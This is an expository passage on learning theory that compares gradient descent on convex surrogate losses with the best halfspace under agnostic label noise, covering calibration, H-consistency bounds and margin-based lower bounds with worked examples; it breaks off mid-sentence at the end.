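# Gradient descent on a convex surrogate loss compared with the best linear classifier in agnostic learning

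## The best halfspace, surrogate losses and gradient descent

A linear classifier assigns one of two labels to an input by taking a weighted sum of the input's features and checking the sign. *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015) lists the perceptron, the support vector machine and AdaBoost among the many methods for finding such a classifier. The goal is to make few mistakes, but training usually minimises a convex loss that gradient descent can handle, so the resulting classifier may not be the one that makes the fewest mistakes. There are fairly sharp mathematical results on how much worse it can be when nothing is assumed about how the labels arose.

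### Halfspaces, zero-one error and OPT

An input is a vector x with d real coordinates, and its label y is +1 or −1. Pairs (x, y) come independently from an unknown distribution. A weight vector w defines the classifier sign(w·x), where sign(t) is +1 for t ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) uses the same convention. The classifier is called a halfspace because the inputs it labels +1 fill one side of a hyperplane. This halfspace is homogeneous, meaning that its hyperplane passes through the origin. Adding a nonzero constant b inside the sign moves the hyperplane off the origin.

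The zero-one error of w is the probability that its label differs from the true one:

err(w) = Pr[sign(w·x) ≠ y].

OPT is the smallest zero-one error of any halfspace on the given distribution. In agnostic learning, the labels may be arbitrary, and the learner tries to achieve an error close to OPT. Equivalently, the best halfspace labels every input, and an adversary then chooses a fraction OPT of the inputs and flips their labels.

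A data set of twenty points on the real line shows most of what can go wrong. It is a small instance of a construction by Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*:

- nine points at x = 0.05 with label +1, and nine at x = −0.05 with label −1;
- one point at x = 1 with label −1, and one at x = −1 with label +1.

In one dimension w is a single number, and only its sign affects the classification. Any w > 0 gets the eighteen inner points right and the two outer ones wrong, for an error of 0.1. Any w < 0 does the reverse, for an error of 0.9. Moving the threshold away from zero does not bring the error below 0.1, so OPT = 0.1 (own calculation).

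The zero-one error on this data set is a step function of w, equal to 0.9 to the left of zero and 0.1 to the right. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The same problem occurs in higher dimensions. On any finite sample, a small change in w usually leaves every classification unchanged, so the error is constant over whole regions and jumps between them. If the inputs have a continuous density, the error on the full distribution does vary with the direction of w, but the gradient of the loss on each example is still zero wherever it exists, so averaging these gradients over a sample also gives zero.

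The zero-one loss is also non-convex. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, point out that a search can get stuck in a local minimum, and minimising the loss on a sample that no halfspace fits perfectly is NP-hard.

### Surrogate losses

The usual way out is to replace the target. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, describes this as the situation of most learning algorithms: the loss that defines success is too hard to optimise, or lacks the differentiability or smoothness that optimisation needs, so training uses another. For halfspaces the substitute is a surrogate loss ℓ, a convex and decreasing function of z = y(w·x). The number z is positive when w classifies x correctly, and its size grows with the distance of x from the boundary and with the length of w. The surrogate risk is the expected loss,

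F(w) = E[ℓ(y(w·x))],

and a surrogate minimiser is a weight vector with the smallest surrogate risk on the full distribution.

The table lists five common losses. A loss is L-Lipschitz if its slope never exceeds L in absolute value, and H-smooth if its slope changes at a rate of at most H. The tail is the loss's behaviour for large positive z, which corresponds to inputs that w classifies correctly by a wide margin.

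| Loss | ℓ(z) | ℓ(0) | Lipschitz constant L | Smoothness constant H | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 1 | none (kink at z = 1) | exactly 0 from z = 1 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − z)² | 1 | none | 2 | exactly 0 from z = 1 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 1 | 1/4 | falls like e^(−z) |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 1 | none | none | e^(−z) |
| Squared | (1 − z)² | 1 | none | 2 | grows like z² |

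The formulas come from Ben-David and colleagues. The constants for the logistic loss come from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, and most of the other constants follow by differentiating twice (own calculation). Unlike the other losses, the squared loss rises again beyond z = 1, so it penalises inputs that are classified correctly by too wide a margin. It equals the (w·x − y)² of linear regression because y² = 1.

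Each column matters for a bound on the classification error. A misclassified input has z ≤ 0 and therefore a loss of at least ℓ(0), so err(w) ≤ F(w)/ℓ(0). The Lipschitz constant limits how large the loss on a badly misclassified input can be. At z = −10 the logistic loss is about 10 and the hinge loss 11, while the squared hinge loss is 121 and the exponential loss about 22,000 (own calculation). Smoothness limits how large a step gradient descent can safely take. The tail determines how large the norm of w must become before the correctly classified inputs stop adding to the risk. A loss that falls only like a power of 1/z is worse in this respect than any decreasing loss in the table.

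*Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) uses "hinge loss" to mean max(0, −z), the loss behind the perceptron algorithm, rather than the usual hinge loss. The conversion above fails for this loss because ℓ(0) = 0, and the zero vector already minimises it.

### Gradient descent and its first step

The learner cannot compute F, because the distribution is unknown. It has n examples (x_i, y_i) and works with the empirical surrogate risk

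F̂(w) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(y_i(w·x_i)).

Gradient descent starts at some w_0, commonly the origin, and repeats

w_(t+1) = w_t − η ∇F̂(w_t), with ∇F̂(w) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ′(y_i(w·x_i)) y_i x_i,

where η is the step size. Convexity of ℓ makes F̂ convex in w, so any local minimum is a global one and the procedure cannot get trapped. At the kink of the hinge loss a subgradient takes the place of the gradient: −yx for an example with z < 1, and zero for the rest. Two variants recur in the literature. Stochastic gradient descent uses a single fresh example at each step in place of the average, which gives the right direction in expectation. Projected gradient descent pulls w back into a ball of fixed radius whenever a step leaves it.

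At the origin every example has z = 0, whatever its input and label. The factor ℓ′(0) is then the same for all of them and comes out of the sum:

w_1 = −η ℓ′(0) · (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i.

Since ℓ′(0) is negative for all five losses, the first step points along the sample average of yx, and the choice of loss affects only its length. The slope at zero is −1/2 for the logistic loss, −1 for the hinge and exponential losses and −2 for the two squared losses (own calculation). A learning method called the Average algorithm outputs an estimate of this direction. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020) observe in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* that it amounts to minimising the squared loss when the inputs are uniform on a sphere.

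The average of yx weights each example by its distance from the origin. The eighteen inner points contribute 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 to the sum, and the two outer points contribute −2. The average is therefore −0.055, so the first step goes left and produces a classifier that is wrong on eighteen of the twenty points. If the inner points were at ±0.2, they would contribute 3.6 and the step would go in the correct direction (own calculation).

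Later steps do not correct this. They weight the examples by −ℓ′(z), which for a convex loss is largest on the inputs that w misclassifies by the most and shrinks on those it already gets right. With the hinge loss and η = 1, w moves left by 0.055 at every step, reaches −0.99 after eighteen steps and then stays near the minimiser at w = −1. The surrogate risk there is 0.945. At w = +1, which classifies eighteen points correctly, it is 1.055, worse than the value of 1 at the origin (own calculation). Gradient descent therefore nearly minimises the surrogate risk, but its zero-one error is 0.9, compared with an OPT of 0.1.

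### Three sources of error

The twenty points can stand for a whole distribution, with probability 1/20 on each. Neither more data nor more steps would then change the outcome, because the surrogate minimiser itself is a bad classifier. This is the mismatch between the surrogate and the zero-one error. It is the part of the gap that survives infinite data and exact optimisation, and proofs isolate it by studying the minimiser of F in place of F̂. Both Diakonikolas and colleagues and Ji and colleagues set up their lower bounds in this way, to rule out sampling as the explanation. (When a classifier may be any function at all, the mismatch disappears for a large family of convex losses, which is the subject of calibration.)

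Sampling error arises because F̂ is an average over n examples and differs from F. It usually hurts, but it can help. Suppose the learner draws ten examples from the twenty-point distribution. With probability 0.9^10, about 35 percent, the sample contains no outer point and gradient descent finds the best halfspace. With a thousand examples, gradient descent almost never finds it (own calculation). More data makes the classifier worse in this example because it brings F̂ closer to F, whose minimizer is not the best halfspace.

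Optimisation error is the amount by which F̂ exceeds its minimum when gradient descent stops. After five of the steps above, w = −0.275 and the surrogate risk is still 0.04 above its minimum, although the zero-one error has already reached its final value of 0.9.

To keep the three apart in a proof, one compares the trained vector w_T with a comparator v. This is the best halfspace's unit vector scaled to a length V. The length makes no difference to the zero-one error but a great deal to the surrogate risk, so the proof is free to pick the most useful V. Adding and subtracting empirical risks gives

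F(w_T) − F(v) = [F(w_T) − F̂(w_T)] + [F̂(w_T) − F̂(v)] + [F̂(v) − F(v)].

The outer brackets are sampling error, and the middle one is at most the optimisation error. Frei and colleagues note that standard tools make all three small, given enough examples and steps. More examples and steps cannot change the relation between F(v) and OPT or the slack in the inequality err(w) ≤ F(w)/ℓ(0). Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split the error similarly but call the mismatch "optimization error", because they attribute it to being unable to minimise the zero-one loss directly.

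### Guarantees and marginals

Results on this problem bound the error of the trained halfspace by a function of OPT plus a term ε, which can be made arbitrarily small with more examples and steps. The strongest bound is OPT + ε. The next strongest is (1 + η)OPT + ε for any chosen η > 0, where η is no longer a step size, followed by C·OPT + ε for some fixed constant C, usually written O(OPT) + ε. The notation Õ(OPT) also allows logarithmic factors such as log(1/OPT). Bounds that use powers of OPT, such as √OPT or OPT^(1/3), are weaker still.

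The difference is large when OPT is small. For OPT = 0.01 and all hidden constants equal to one, apart from C = 2, the bounds are as follows (own calculation):

| Form of the bound | Value at OPT = 0.01 | Value at OPT = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2·OPT | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| OPT·log(1/OPT) | 0.046 | 0.0009 |
| √OPT | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| OPT^(1/3) | 0.22 | 0.046 |

A bound of C·OPT stays within a constant factor of OPT, while the ratio of √OPT to OPT grows without limit as OPT approaches zero. These bounds are not very informative when OPT is large. For example, if OPT exceeds 1/C, a bound of C·OPT is greater than one, so every classifier satisfies it. Lower bounds use the notation Ω. If the surrogate minimiser has error Ω(√OPT) on some distribution, its error there is at least a positive constant times √OPT.

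Without restrictions the twenty points already rule out any useful guarantee of this kind for a surrogate minimiser. Most positive results therefore assume something about the marginal, the distribution of the inputs alone, and leave the labels free. Four families matter most:

- The standard Gaussian has independent normal coordinates, and its density falls off like e^(−r²/2) at distance r from the origin.
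- An isotropic log-concave marginal has mean zero, identity covariance and a density whose logarithm is concave. The Gaussian belongs here, and so does the uniform distribution on a convex body after rescaling.
- A sub-exponential marginal satisfies Pr(|u·x| ≥ t) ≤ α₁e^(−t/α₂) for every unit vector u and every t > 0, with constants α₁ and α₂. Isotropic log-concave marginals qualify, with constants that do not depend on the dimension.
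- An s-heavy-tailed marginal, with s > 2, may have two-dimensional projections whose density falls only like 1/(r + 1)^(2+s).

Tails matter because a flipped label far from the origin contributes so much to the gradient. The inputs must also be spread out near the origin. Gradient descent fails on the twenty points because they lack this spread, even though they have no tail. Diakonikolas and colleagues combine both requirements in the definition of a well-behaved marginal. The density of its projection onto any plane is at least 1/U within distance R of the origin, for constants U and R, and is bounded everywhere by a function that depends only on the distance from the origin and has a bounded integral. The Gaussian and all isotropic log-concave marginals are well-behaved, and so are the heavy-tailed marginals in their comparison.

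For well-behaved marginals, the probability that two homogeneous halfspaces disagree is within constant factors of the angle between their weight vectors. The error of a trained halfspace is therefore at most OPT plus a constant times its angle to the best halfspace. This relation fails on the twenty points, where nine tenths of the inputs lie within 0.05 of the best boundary. The points satisfy the sub-exponential condition, as every bounded set does, but they are not well-behaved.

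## Calibration, and why it does not carry over to halfspaces

If the classifier can be any function of the input, minimizing the surrogate risk also minimizes the zero-one error for every loss in the table above. The theory behind this is called classification calibration. It relies on choosing each input's score separately, which a halfspace does not allow.

### Calibrated losses

Let p(x) be the probability that the label is +1 given the input x. Let f be a function that gives each input a real score f(x), and let sign(f(x)) be the predicted label. The Bayes classifier predicts the more probable label at every input. Its error, err* = E[min(p(x), 1 − p(x))], is the smallest that any classifier can reach, so it is at most OPT.

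At a single input with p = p(x), a score a has the expected loss

C_p(a) = p·ℓ(a) + (1 − p)·ℓ(−a).

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call ℓ classification-calibrated if, for every p other than 1/2, forcing the score to be zero or to have the wrong sign raises the smallest achievable C_p. This is a weak condition, equivalent to requiring that minimizing the loss give the right label on a distribution with only one input.

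Bartlett and colleagues show that a convex loss ℓ meets the definition exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. Under this condition, C_p has slope (2p − 1)ℓ′(0) at a = 0. If p > 1/2, this slope is negative, so some positive score has a lower expected loss than zero, and by convexity no negative score does. The argument fails if ℓ has a kink at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2z) for z ≤ 0 and e^(−z) for z > 0, which is decreasing and strictly convex. Its C_p is smallest at a = 0 for every p between 1/3 and 2/3, so the best score is the same for p = 0.4 as for p = 0.6 (own calculation). The hinge loss meets the condition because its kink is at z = 1, but the perceptron loss max(0, −z) does not, because its kink is at zero.

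### The transform ψ

Write F(f) = E[ℓ(y·f(x))] for the surrogate risk of a score function and F* for its smallest value over all measurable functions. Bartlett and colleagues prove that every f satisfies

ψ(err(f) − err*) ≤ F(f) − F*,

where, for a convex calibrated loss,

ψ(θ) = ℓ(0) − min_a C_p(a) at p = (1 + θ)/2.

ψ(θ) is the extra expected surrogate loss from a score of zero, compared with the best score, at an input whose two labels differ in probability by θ.

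The proof starts from the excess error, which is the average over all inputs of the amount f adds to the probability of a mistake. This amount is |2p(x) − 1| where f disagrees with the Bayes classifier and zero elsewhere. Because ψ is convex, ψ of the excess error is at most the average of ψ applied to these amounts (Jensen's inequality). Inputs where the two classifiers agree contribute nothing to this average, since ψ(0) = 0. Where they disagree, f(x) has the wrong sign, so C_p(f(x)) exceeds the minimum of C_p by at least ψ(|2p(x) − 1|). The average, and therefore ψ of the excess error, is at most F(f) − F*.

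| Loss | Score that minimises C_p | ψ(θ) | Largest excess error if F(f) − F* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | sign(2p − 1) | θ | 0.01 |
| Squared and squared hinge | 2p − 1 | θ² | 0.10 |
| Exponential | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.14 |
| Logistic | log(p/(1 − p)) | ½(1 + θ)log(1 + θ) + ½(1 − θ)log(1 − θ) | 0.14 |

Zhang (2004) computes the minimum of C_p for all five losses in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, and the logistic row follows from this. I calculated the last column myself. In Zhang's bound of the same kind, the excess error is at most F(f) − F* for the hinge loss, √(F(f) − F*) for the two squared losses and √(2(F(f) − F*)) for the exponential and logistic losses. Without further assumptions ψ cannot be improved, because for every θ Bartlett and colleagues construct a distribution and a function with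 excess error θ and excess surrogate risk arbitrarily close to ψ(θ).

The hinge loss looks best in the last column, but when the labels are noisy, its minimising score is always +1 or −1. This means p(x) cannot be recovered from it, as it can from the other losses' minimising scores. Zhang considers this a significant disadvantage of the hinge loss, since its scores do not reliably show how confident a prediction is.

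### The premise that fails

Bartlett and colleagues state their premise openly. They take the class of classifiers to be all measurable functions, in order to set aside the errors that come from the size of the class. The inequality with ψ still holds for f(x) = w·x, because it holds for every f. What a learner restricted to halfspaces loses is the ability to make the right-hand side small. With F_lin for the smallest surrogate risk of any weight vector,

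F(w) − F* = [F(w) − F_lin] + [F_lin − F*].

Training reduces only the first bracketed term. The second is the approximation error, which also appears in Zhang's bound. Bartlett and colleagues knowingly accept the surrogate's approximation error instead of comparing the trained classifier with the best one in its class, because that comparison is computationally infeasible for typical classes.

The approximation error arises because a halfspace's scores cannot be set independently for each input. The score of 2x is twice the score of x, and the d coordinates of w determine the scores of all inputs. In general, no w produces the minimising scores in the table.

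Even when the Bayes classifier is a halfspace, minimizing a calibrated loss over linear classifiers can fail to find it. Ben-David and colleagues describe calibration as relevant in exactly this case. Take three equally likely inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), whose labels are +1 with probability 0.6, 0.4 and 1. The weight vector (2, −1) gives them scores of 2, −1 and 1, so the Bayes classifier is a homogeneous halfspace, with error 0.267. The squared loss is smallest at scores of 0.2, −0.2 and 1, but a linear classifier's third score must be the sum of the other two. Under this constraint, the minimizer is w = (0.533, 0.133), which mislabels the second input and has error 0.333 (own calculation).

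Calibration carries over to halfspaces if the minimising score is itself linear in x. For logistic regression, this means that the log-odds log(p(x)/(1 − p(x))) equal w·x for some w, which is the standard model behind the method. The hinge loss fails this condition when the inputs have a density and the labels are noisy everywhere, because its minimising score then jumps between −1 and +1, which no linear function does.

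One can also restore the premise by replacing halfspaces with a richer class. Zhang shows that, with suitable regularisation, some kernel methods, which fit a linear function in a much richer feature space, approach err* on any distribution as the sample grows. Ben-David and colleagues object that such arguments are typically only asymptotic without strong assumptions. The resulting classifier is also generally not a halfspace in the original inputs, so these results concern a different question.

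### The four-point example

The twenty points of the previous section belong to a family with two parameters, ν and M. The input x takes the values ±1 and ±M, where 0 < M < 1. The product yx equals −1 with probability ν and M with probability 1 − ν, and both signs of x are equally likely. The twenty points have ν = 0.1 and M = 0.05. A positive w misclassifies only the points x = ±1, and OPT = ν when ν ≤ 1/3, even when thresholds are allowed (own calculation).

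The surrogate risk and its slope at the origin are

F(w) = ν·ℓ(−w) + (1 − ν)·ℓ(Mw),

F′(0) = ℓ′(0)·[(1 − ν)M − ν] = ℓ′(0)·E[yx].

If E[yx] is negative, F increases at the origin, because ℓ′(0) is negative too. Since F is convex, it is at least F(0) everywhere to the right of the origin, and it is below F(0) just to the left. Every minimiser is therefore negative and has error 1 − ν. If E[yx] is positive, the same argument gives a positive minimiser with error ν. The minimiser changes sign at M = ν/(1 − ν), which is 0.111 for ν = 0.1.

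The argument used nothing about ℓ except convexity and a negative slope at zero, which is the condition for calibration. The losses therefore disagree about the length of the minimiser but never about its sign (own calculation):

| Loss | Minimiser at M = 0.05 | Minimiser at M = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | −1 | 5 |
| Logistic | −1.20 | 1.29 |
| Exponential | −0.76 | 0.49 |
| Squared and squared hinge | −0.54 | 0.59 |
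| Zero-one error, all losses | 90% | 10% |

The first gradient step from the origin also points along E[yx], so on the full distribution it already has the final sign. Adding a threshold b would not help, because replacing (x, y) by (−x, −y) leaves the distribution unchanged. The thresholds b and −b therefore give the same surrogate risk, and by convexity b = 0 gives a risk no higher than theirs (own calculation).

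This is consistent with the inequality with ψ. Each of the four inputs has a definite label, so err* = 0, and a function that scores each input +1 or −1 to match its label has zero hinge risk. The inequality therefore guarantees that a classifier's error is at most its hinge risk. At M = 0.05, the best weight vector has a hinge risk of 0.945 and an error of 0.9, so the bound is nearly exact. At M = 0.2, the hinge risk is 0.6, six times the true error of 0.1, which is the lowest any halfspace can achieve (own calculation).

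### Why the worst case is 1 and not 1 − ν

Ben-David and colleagues define a misclassification error guarantee for each loss as the largest error of a surrogate minimiser over all distributions on which some halfspace has error at most ν. They show that it equals 1 for every ν > 0, whereas the four points give only 1 − ν.

If OPT is exactly ν, a surrogate minimiser has error at most 1 − ν, ignoring inputs that lie exactly on the boundary. This is because reversing w turns an error of e into 1 − e, which must be at least OPT. The supremum is still 1 because the definition only requires OPT to be at most ν, so it includes distributions with a much smaller OPT. For example, replacing ν with 0.001 and setting M = 0.0005 gives a distribution on which the best halfspace has error 0.1% and the minimiser 99.9%. This distribution also counts towards the supremum for ν = 0.1. Shrinking OPT further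 brings the error as close to 1 as one likes (own calculation).

Ties can also produce a large error. Ben-David and colleagues count a score of exactly zero as a mistake whatever the label, so at M = ν/(1 − ν), where w = 0 is a minimiser, the error is already 1. If sign(0) were +1, it would be 1/2.

A small OPT alone therefore does not prevent this failure, which still occurs if the inner points are placed closer to the boundary. Bounds that assume a margin exclude this case because the assumption keeps M away from zero.

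### H-consistency bounds

More recent work tries to repair calibration by building the class of classifiers into the bound. It is motivated partly by Long and Servedio's 2013 finding that, within a restricted class, minimising a calibrated loss can leave a constant error while minimising an uncalibrated one brings the error to zero. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) recall this finding in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*.

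Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, replace err* and F* by the best values within a class H. For halfspaces, the simplest bound of this type would be

err(w) − OPT ≤ g(F(w) − F_lin)

for some non-decreasing function g and all distributions. This looks like exactly what one needs, because the right-hand side is g(0) at the surrogate minimiser. The four points rule it out, however. The left-hand side is 1 − 2ν there, with ν as small as one likes, so g(0) must be at least 1 and the bound is empty for every convex calibrated loss (own calculation).

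The general theorems of Awasthi and colleagues therefore hold only with an extra term, the minimizability gap. For a surrogate loss it is

G_ℓ = F_lin − E_x[ min_w C_p(x)(w·x) ].

In the expectation, each input gets its own best weight vector, whereas F_lin uses a single one for all inputs. The gap is the cost of that restriction and is never negative. The zero-one loss has a gap of its own, G_01. If the class can give either label to every input, as homogeneous halfspaces can everywhere except at the origin, the best error at a single input is min(p, 1 − p), so G_01 = OPT − err*. With a suitable convex function Ψ, which plays the role of ψ, the bound reads

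Ψ(err(w) − OPT + G_01) ≤ F(w) − F_lin + G_ℓ.

Substituting G_01 shows that the left-hand side is Ψ(err(w) − err*). OPT cancels, so the bound again compares w with the Bayes classifier. If the weights have no length limit, w·x can take any value at any given nonzero input. The minimum inside the expectation is then the minimum over all scores, so G_ℓ is the whole approximation error F_lin − F*, and the bound is the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues in different notation (own calculation).

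The two differ when the class limits the weights. Awasthi and colleagues consider inputs in the unit ball, weights of length at most W and a threshold of size at most β. Their function Ψ(θ) is min(β, 1)·θ for the hinge loss. For the squared hinge loss, it is θ² up to θ = β and 2βθ − β² beyond. The threshold matters because at x = 0 only the threshold can make the score nonzero. For homogeneous halfspaces β = 0, so Ψ is zero and the distribution-free bound gives no guarantee. Their distribution-dependent theorem can still give a useful bound, because it only needs Ψ to be valid at the inputs that occur.

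### The gap on the four points

The table below gives the gaps and the resulting guarantees for the surrogate minimiser under the hinge loss with ν = 0.1 (own calculation). Every row has G_01 = 0.1.

| Weights allowed | M | F_lin | Expected loss with a separate w per input | G_ℓ | Ψ(θ) | Guaranteed error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.05 | 0.945 | 0 | 0.945 | θ | 0.945 | 0.9 |
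| all | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | θ | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| \|w\| ≤ 1 | 0.05 | 0.945 | 0.855 | 0.09 | 0.05θ | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| \|w\| ≤ 1 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.2θ | 1 | 0.1 |

If w is unrestricted and can be chosen separately for each input, every input can reach a score of 1 with the correct sign, so the hinge loss is zero. In general, the gap is then (1 − ν)(1 + M) when M is below ν/(1 − ν) and ν(1 + 1/M) when M is above it. Both expressions equal 1 at M = ν/(1 − ν).

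Limiting the weights to |w| ≤ 1 shrinks the gap at M = 0.05 from 0.945 to 0.09. But the inner points can then score at most 0.05, so giving them the wrong sign adds only 0.05 to the hinge loss, and Ψ becomes twenty times flatter. Because the guarantee depends on Ψ as well as the gap, it worsens from 0.945 to a value above 1.

### What the bounds add

Unlike a statement about limits, an H-consistency bound holds for every weight vector at any stage of training. Zhong combines it with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class can fit random labels, to get bounds for minimisers of the empirical surrogate risk. If F(w) is within ε of F_lin, the general form in Mao and colleagues is

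err(w) − OPT ≤ Γ(ε) + Γ(G_ℓ) − G_01,

where Γ is a concave function, the inverse of Ψ when Ψ has one. This separates the contribution of incomplete training from the part that remains when training is perfect.

Mao and colleagues also show that, near zero, Γ grows like a square root for every convex loss that is twice continuously differentiable with a negative slope and positive curvature at zero, and linearly for calibrated piecewise linear losses such as the hinge. Since the usual smooth losses all share the square root, they conclude that the gap is the main difference between them. Smooth losses without curvature at zero can avoid the square root, and *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) presents smooth losses with linear rates. For example, if ℓ is a straight line between −c and c, a score of ±c gives ψ(θ) ≥ c·|ℓ′(0)|·θ (own calculation). The result on the four points is the same, because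 such a loss is still convex and its minimiser still has the sign of E[yx].

*Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) refines Γ by multiplying the surrogate terms by a factor that depends on the predictor, and *Multi-Class H-Consistency Bounds* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2022) treats more than two labels. The gaps remain in the enhanced bounds. They vanish if the class contains all measurable functions or if the problem is realizable, but neither is the agnostic case. For a loss that falls to zero, realizable means that some halfspace labels every input correctly and the weights may grow without limit.

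Awasthi and colleagues call their guarantees significantly stronger than the results of Ben-David and colleagues for linear predictors. They are more general, in that they cover every predictor in the class and many classes. For a comparison with OPT the ranking is less clear. At the surrogate minimiser ε = 0, and what remains is

err(w) − OPT ≤ Γ(G_ℓ) − G_01.

The right-hand side depends on the unknown distribution, and Awasthi and colleagues write that one "cannot hope to estimate or minimize" the gap. No theorem can bound the right-hand side by a small function of OPT for all distributions, because it would also bound the minimiser's error by a small function of OPT, and the four points are a counterexample to that. On those points with M = 0.05 and unlimited weights, the right-hand side is 0.845 for the hinge loss and the true excess is 0.8 (own calculation).

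## Margins and the choice of surrogate loss

If most inputs must lie at least some distance from the best halfspace's boundary, the error of the surrogate minimiser has a useful upper bound that depends on the loss. The inner points of the four-point example do not have to keep such a distance.

### Margin error

Scale the inputs so that they lie in the unit ball, which means B_X = 1. For a unit vector u and a threshold b, |u·x + b| is the distance of x from the boundary. The margin error of this halfspace at margin γ is

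Pr[y(u·x + b) < γ],

the probability that an input lies on the wrong side of the boundary or within γ of it. Let ν be the smallest margin error of any halfspace. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *The complexity of learning halfspaces using generalized linear methods*, use this definition with ≤ in place of <. Ben-David and colleagues express the margin through the length of the weights: a vector of length 1/γ gives a score of at least 1, with the correct sign, to exactly those inputs that it gets right by γ or more.

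Every misclassified input counts towards the margin error, so ν is at least OPT, and it can be much larger. On the twenty points, the smallest margin error of a homogeneous halfspace equals the OPT of 0.1 when γ ≤ 0.05, but rises to 0.9 for larger γ because the eighteen inner points then lie too close to the boundary (own calculation). A bound in terms of ν is therefore weaker than one in terms of OPT. It helps only if some halfspace classifies nearly all inputs correctly by a margin of at least γ.

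### An upper bound for the hinge loss

Suppose the halfspace with margin error ν is homogeneous, and let the comparator v be its unit vector scaled to length V = 1/γ. Write ŵ for the surrogate minimiser under the hinge loss. Then

F(v) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ν, because inputs that v gets right by γ have zero loss and the others at most 1 + 1/γ;

err(ŵ) ≤ F(ŵ) ≤ F(v) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ν, because the hinge loss is at least 1 on every mistake.

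Ben-David and colleagues state the same bound for halfspaces with a threshold. But their argument requires scores between −1/γ and 1/γ, and a threshold can produce scores outside that range. An input can then lie almost 2 away from the boundary, so the argument gives the factor 1 + 2/γ, which Daniely and colleagues use. A finite sample adds a term of order 1/(γ²n).

The bound is below 1 only if ν < γ/(1 + γ). The minimiser in the four-point example changes sign at the same threshold, since M = ν/(1 − ν) is equivalent to ν = M/(1 + M) (own calculation).

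Spread-out data do not satisfy the condition. If the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in three dimensions, u·x is uniform on [−1, 1], so the band within γ of any homogeneous boundary has probability γ, and in higher dimensions the probability is larger. The margin error of a homogeneous halfspace is therefore at least γ, and the bound is at least 1 + γ for every γ (own calculation).

### A lower bound for every convex loss

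Ben-David and colleagues prove that no convex loss improves on the hinge loss by more than a factor of two in the worst case. For every convex ℓ, the largest error of a surrogate minimiser, over all distributions with margin error at most ν, is at least

min{(1 + 1/γ)ν/2, 1/2}.

Their construction puts three groups of points on a line:

- a far group with probability ν at x = −1, with label +1;
- a middle group with probability β at x = −γ, with label −1;
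- a majority with probability 1 − β − ν at x = γ, with label +1.

The halfspace with its boundary at zero gets only the far group wrong, so its error and its margin error are both ν. A classifier that labels everything +1 gets only the middle group wrong and has error β. Under the hinge loss, a constant score of 1 has risk 2β, whereas the halfspace needs a slope of 1/γ and has risk (1 + 1/γ)ν. The risk changes linearly with the slope between these two, so the constant classifier has the lowest risk in this range whenever β < (1 + 1/γ)ν/2.

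Suppose ν = 0.001, γ = 0.01 and β = 0.05. The constant classifier then has a hinge risk of 0.100, and the good halfspace has a hinge risk of 0.101. Training therefore produces a classifier with an error of 5%, although the good halfspace has an error of 0.1% (own calculation).

For other losses Ben-David and colleagues compare ℓ with a scaled hinge loss that lies below it. If ℓ is differentiable, there is also a direct argument (own calculation). Let f(x) = wx + b be the minimiser, and let g_far, g_mid and g_maj be the values of −ℓ′ at the three groups. Setting the derivatives of the risk with respect to b and w to zero gives

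νg_far − βg_mid + (1 − β − ν)g_maj = 0,

−νg_far + γβg_mid + γ(1 − β − ν)g_maj = 0,

and eliminating g_maj leaves

βg_mid = ½(1 + 1/γ)·νg_far.

If β is below (1 + 1/γ)ν/2, then g_mid is greater than g_far. A convex loss is steeper at smaller z, so the middle group has a smaller z than the far group, which means −f(−γ) < f(−1). If f labels the middle group correctly, then f(−γ) is negative and f(−1) is positive, so f slopes downwards, is still negative at γ and mislabels the majority. The minimiser therefore mislabels at least one large group.

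The constant 1/γ arises because a point's effect on the gradient is proportional to its distance from the boundary. It therefore takes about 1/γ points at distance γ to offset one mislabelled point at distance 1.

Replacing the line with a richer function class does not remove this factor when the sample size is moderate. Daniely and colleagues study learners that map the inputs into another space through a kernel and then minimise any convex loss there. If such a learner uses a number of examples polynomial in 1/γ, its error on some distribution is at least ν/γ, up to logarithmic factors. Their distribution has clean points at ±γ and a little random noise around zero. A function must be steep to change sign between −γ and γ, and the noise gives steep functions a high loss. The best efficient method they cite guarantees an error of order ν/(γ√log(1/γ)), which is only slightly better than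 the hinge bound. A kernel method needs a number of examples exponential in a power of 1/γ to get within a constant factor of ν on every distribution.

### How the losses compare

The equation for g_mid also shows where the losses differ. As β grows, the minimiser eventually starts to label the middle group correctly. At that point f(−γ) = 0, so g_mid = −ℓ′(0), and the switch happens at

β* = ½(1 + 1/γ)ν · ℓ′(z_far)/ℓ′(0),

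where z_far is the value of z at the far group. The last factor measures how much steeper the loss is on a badly misclassified input than at the boundary. For the hinge loss it is 1. For the logistic loss it is at most 2, since the slope only goes from −1/2 to −1. For the squared hinge and exponential losses it has no upper limit (own calculation).

Ben-David and colleagues obtain the same ranking from separate lower bounds for each loss. In terms of 1/γ, these are:

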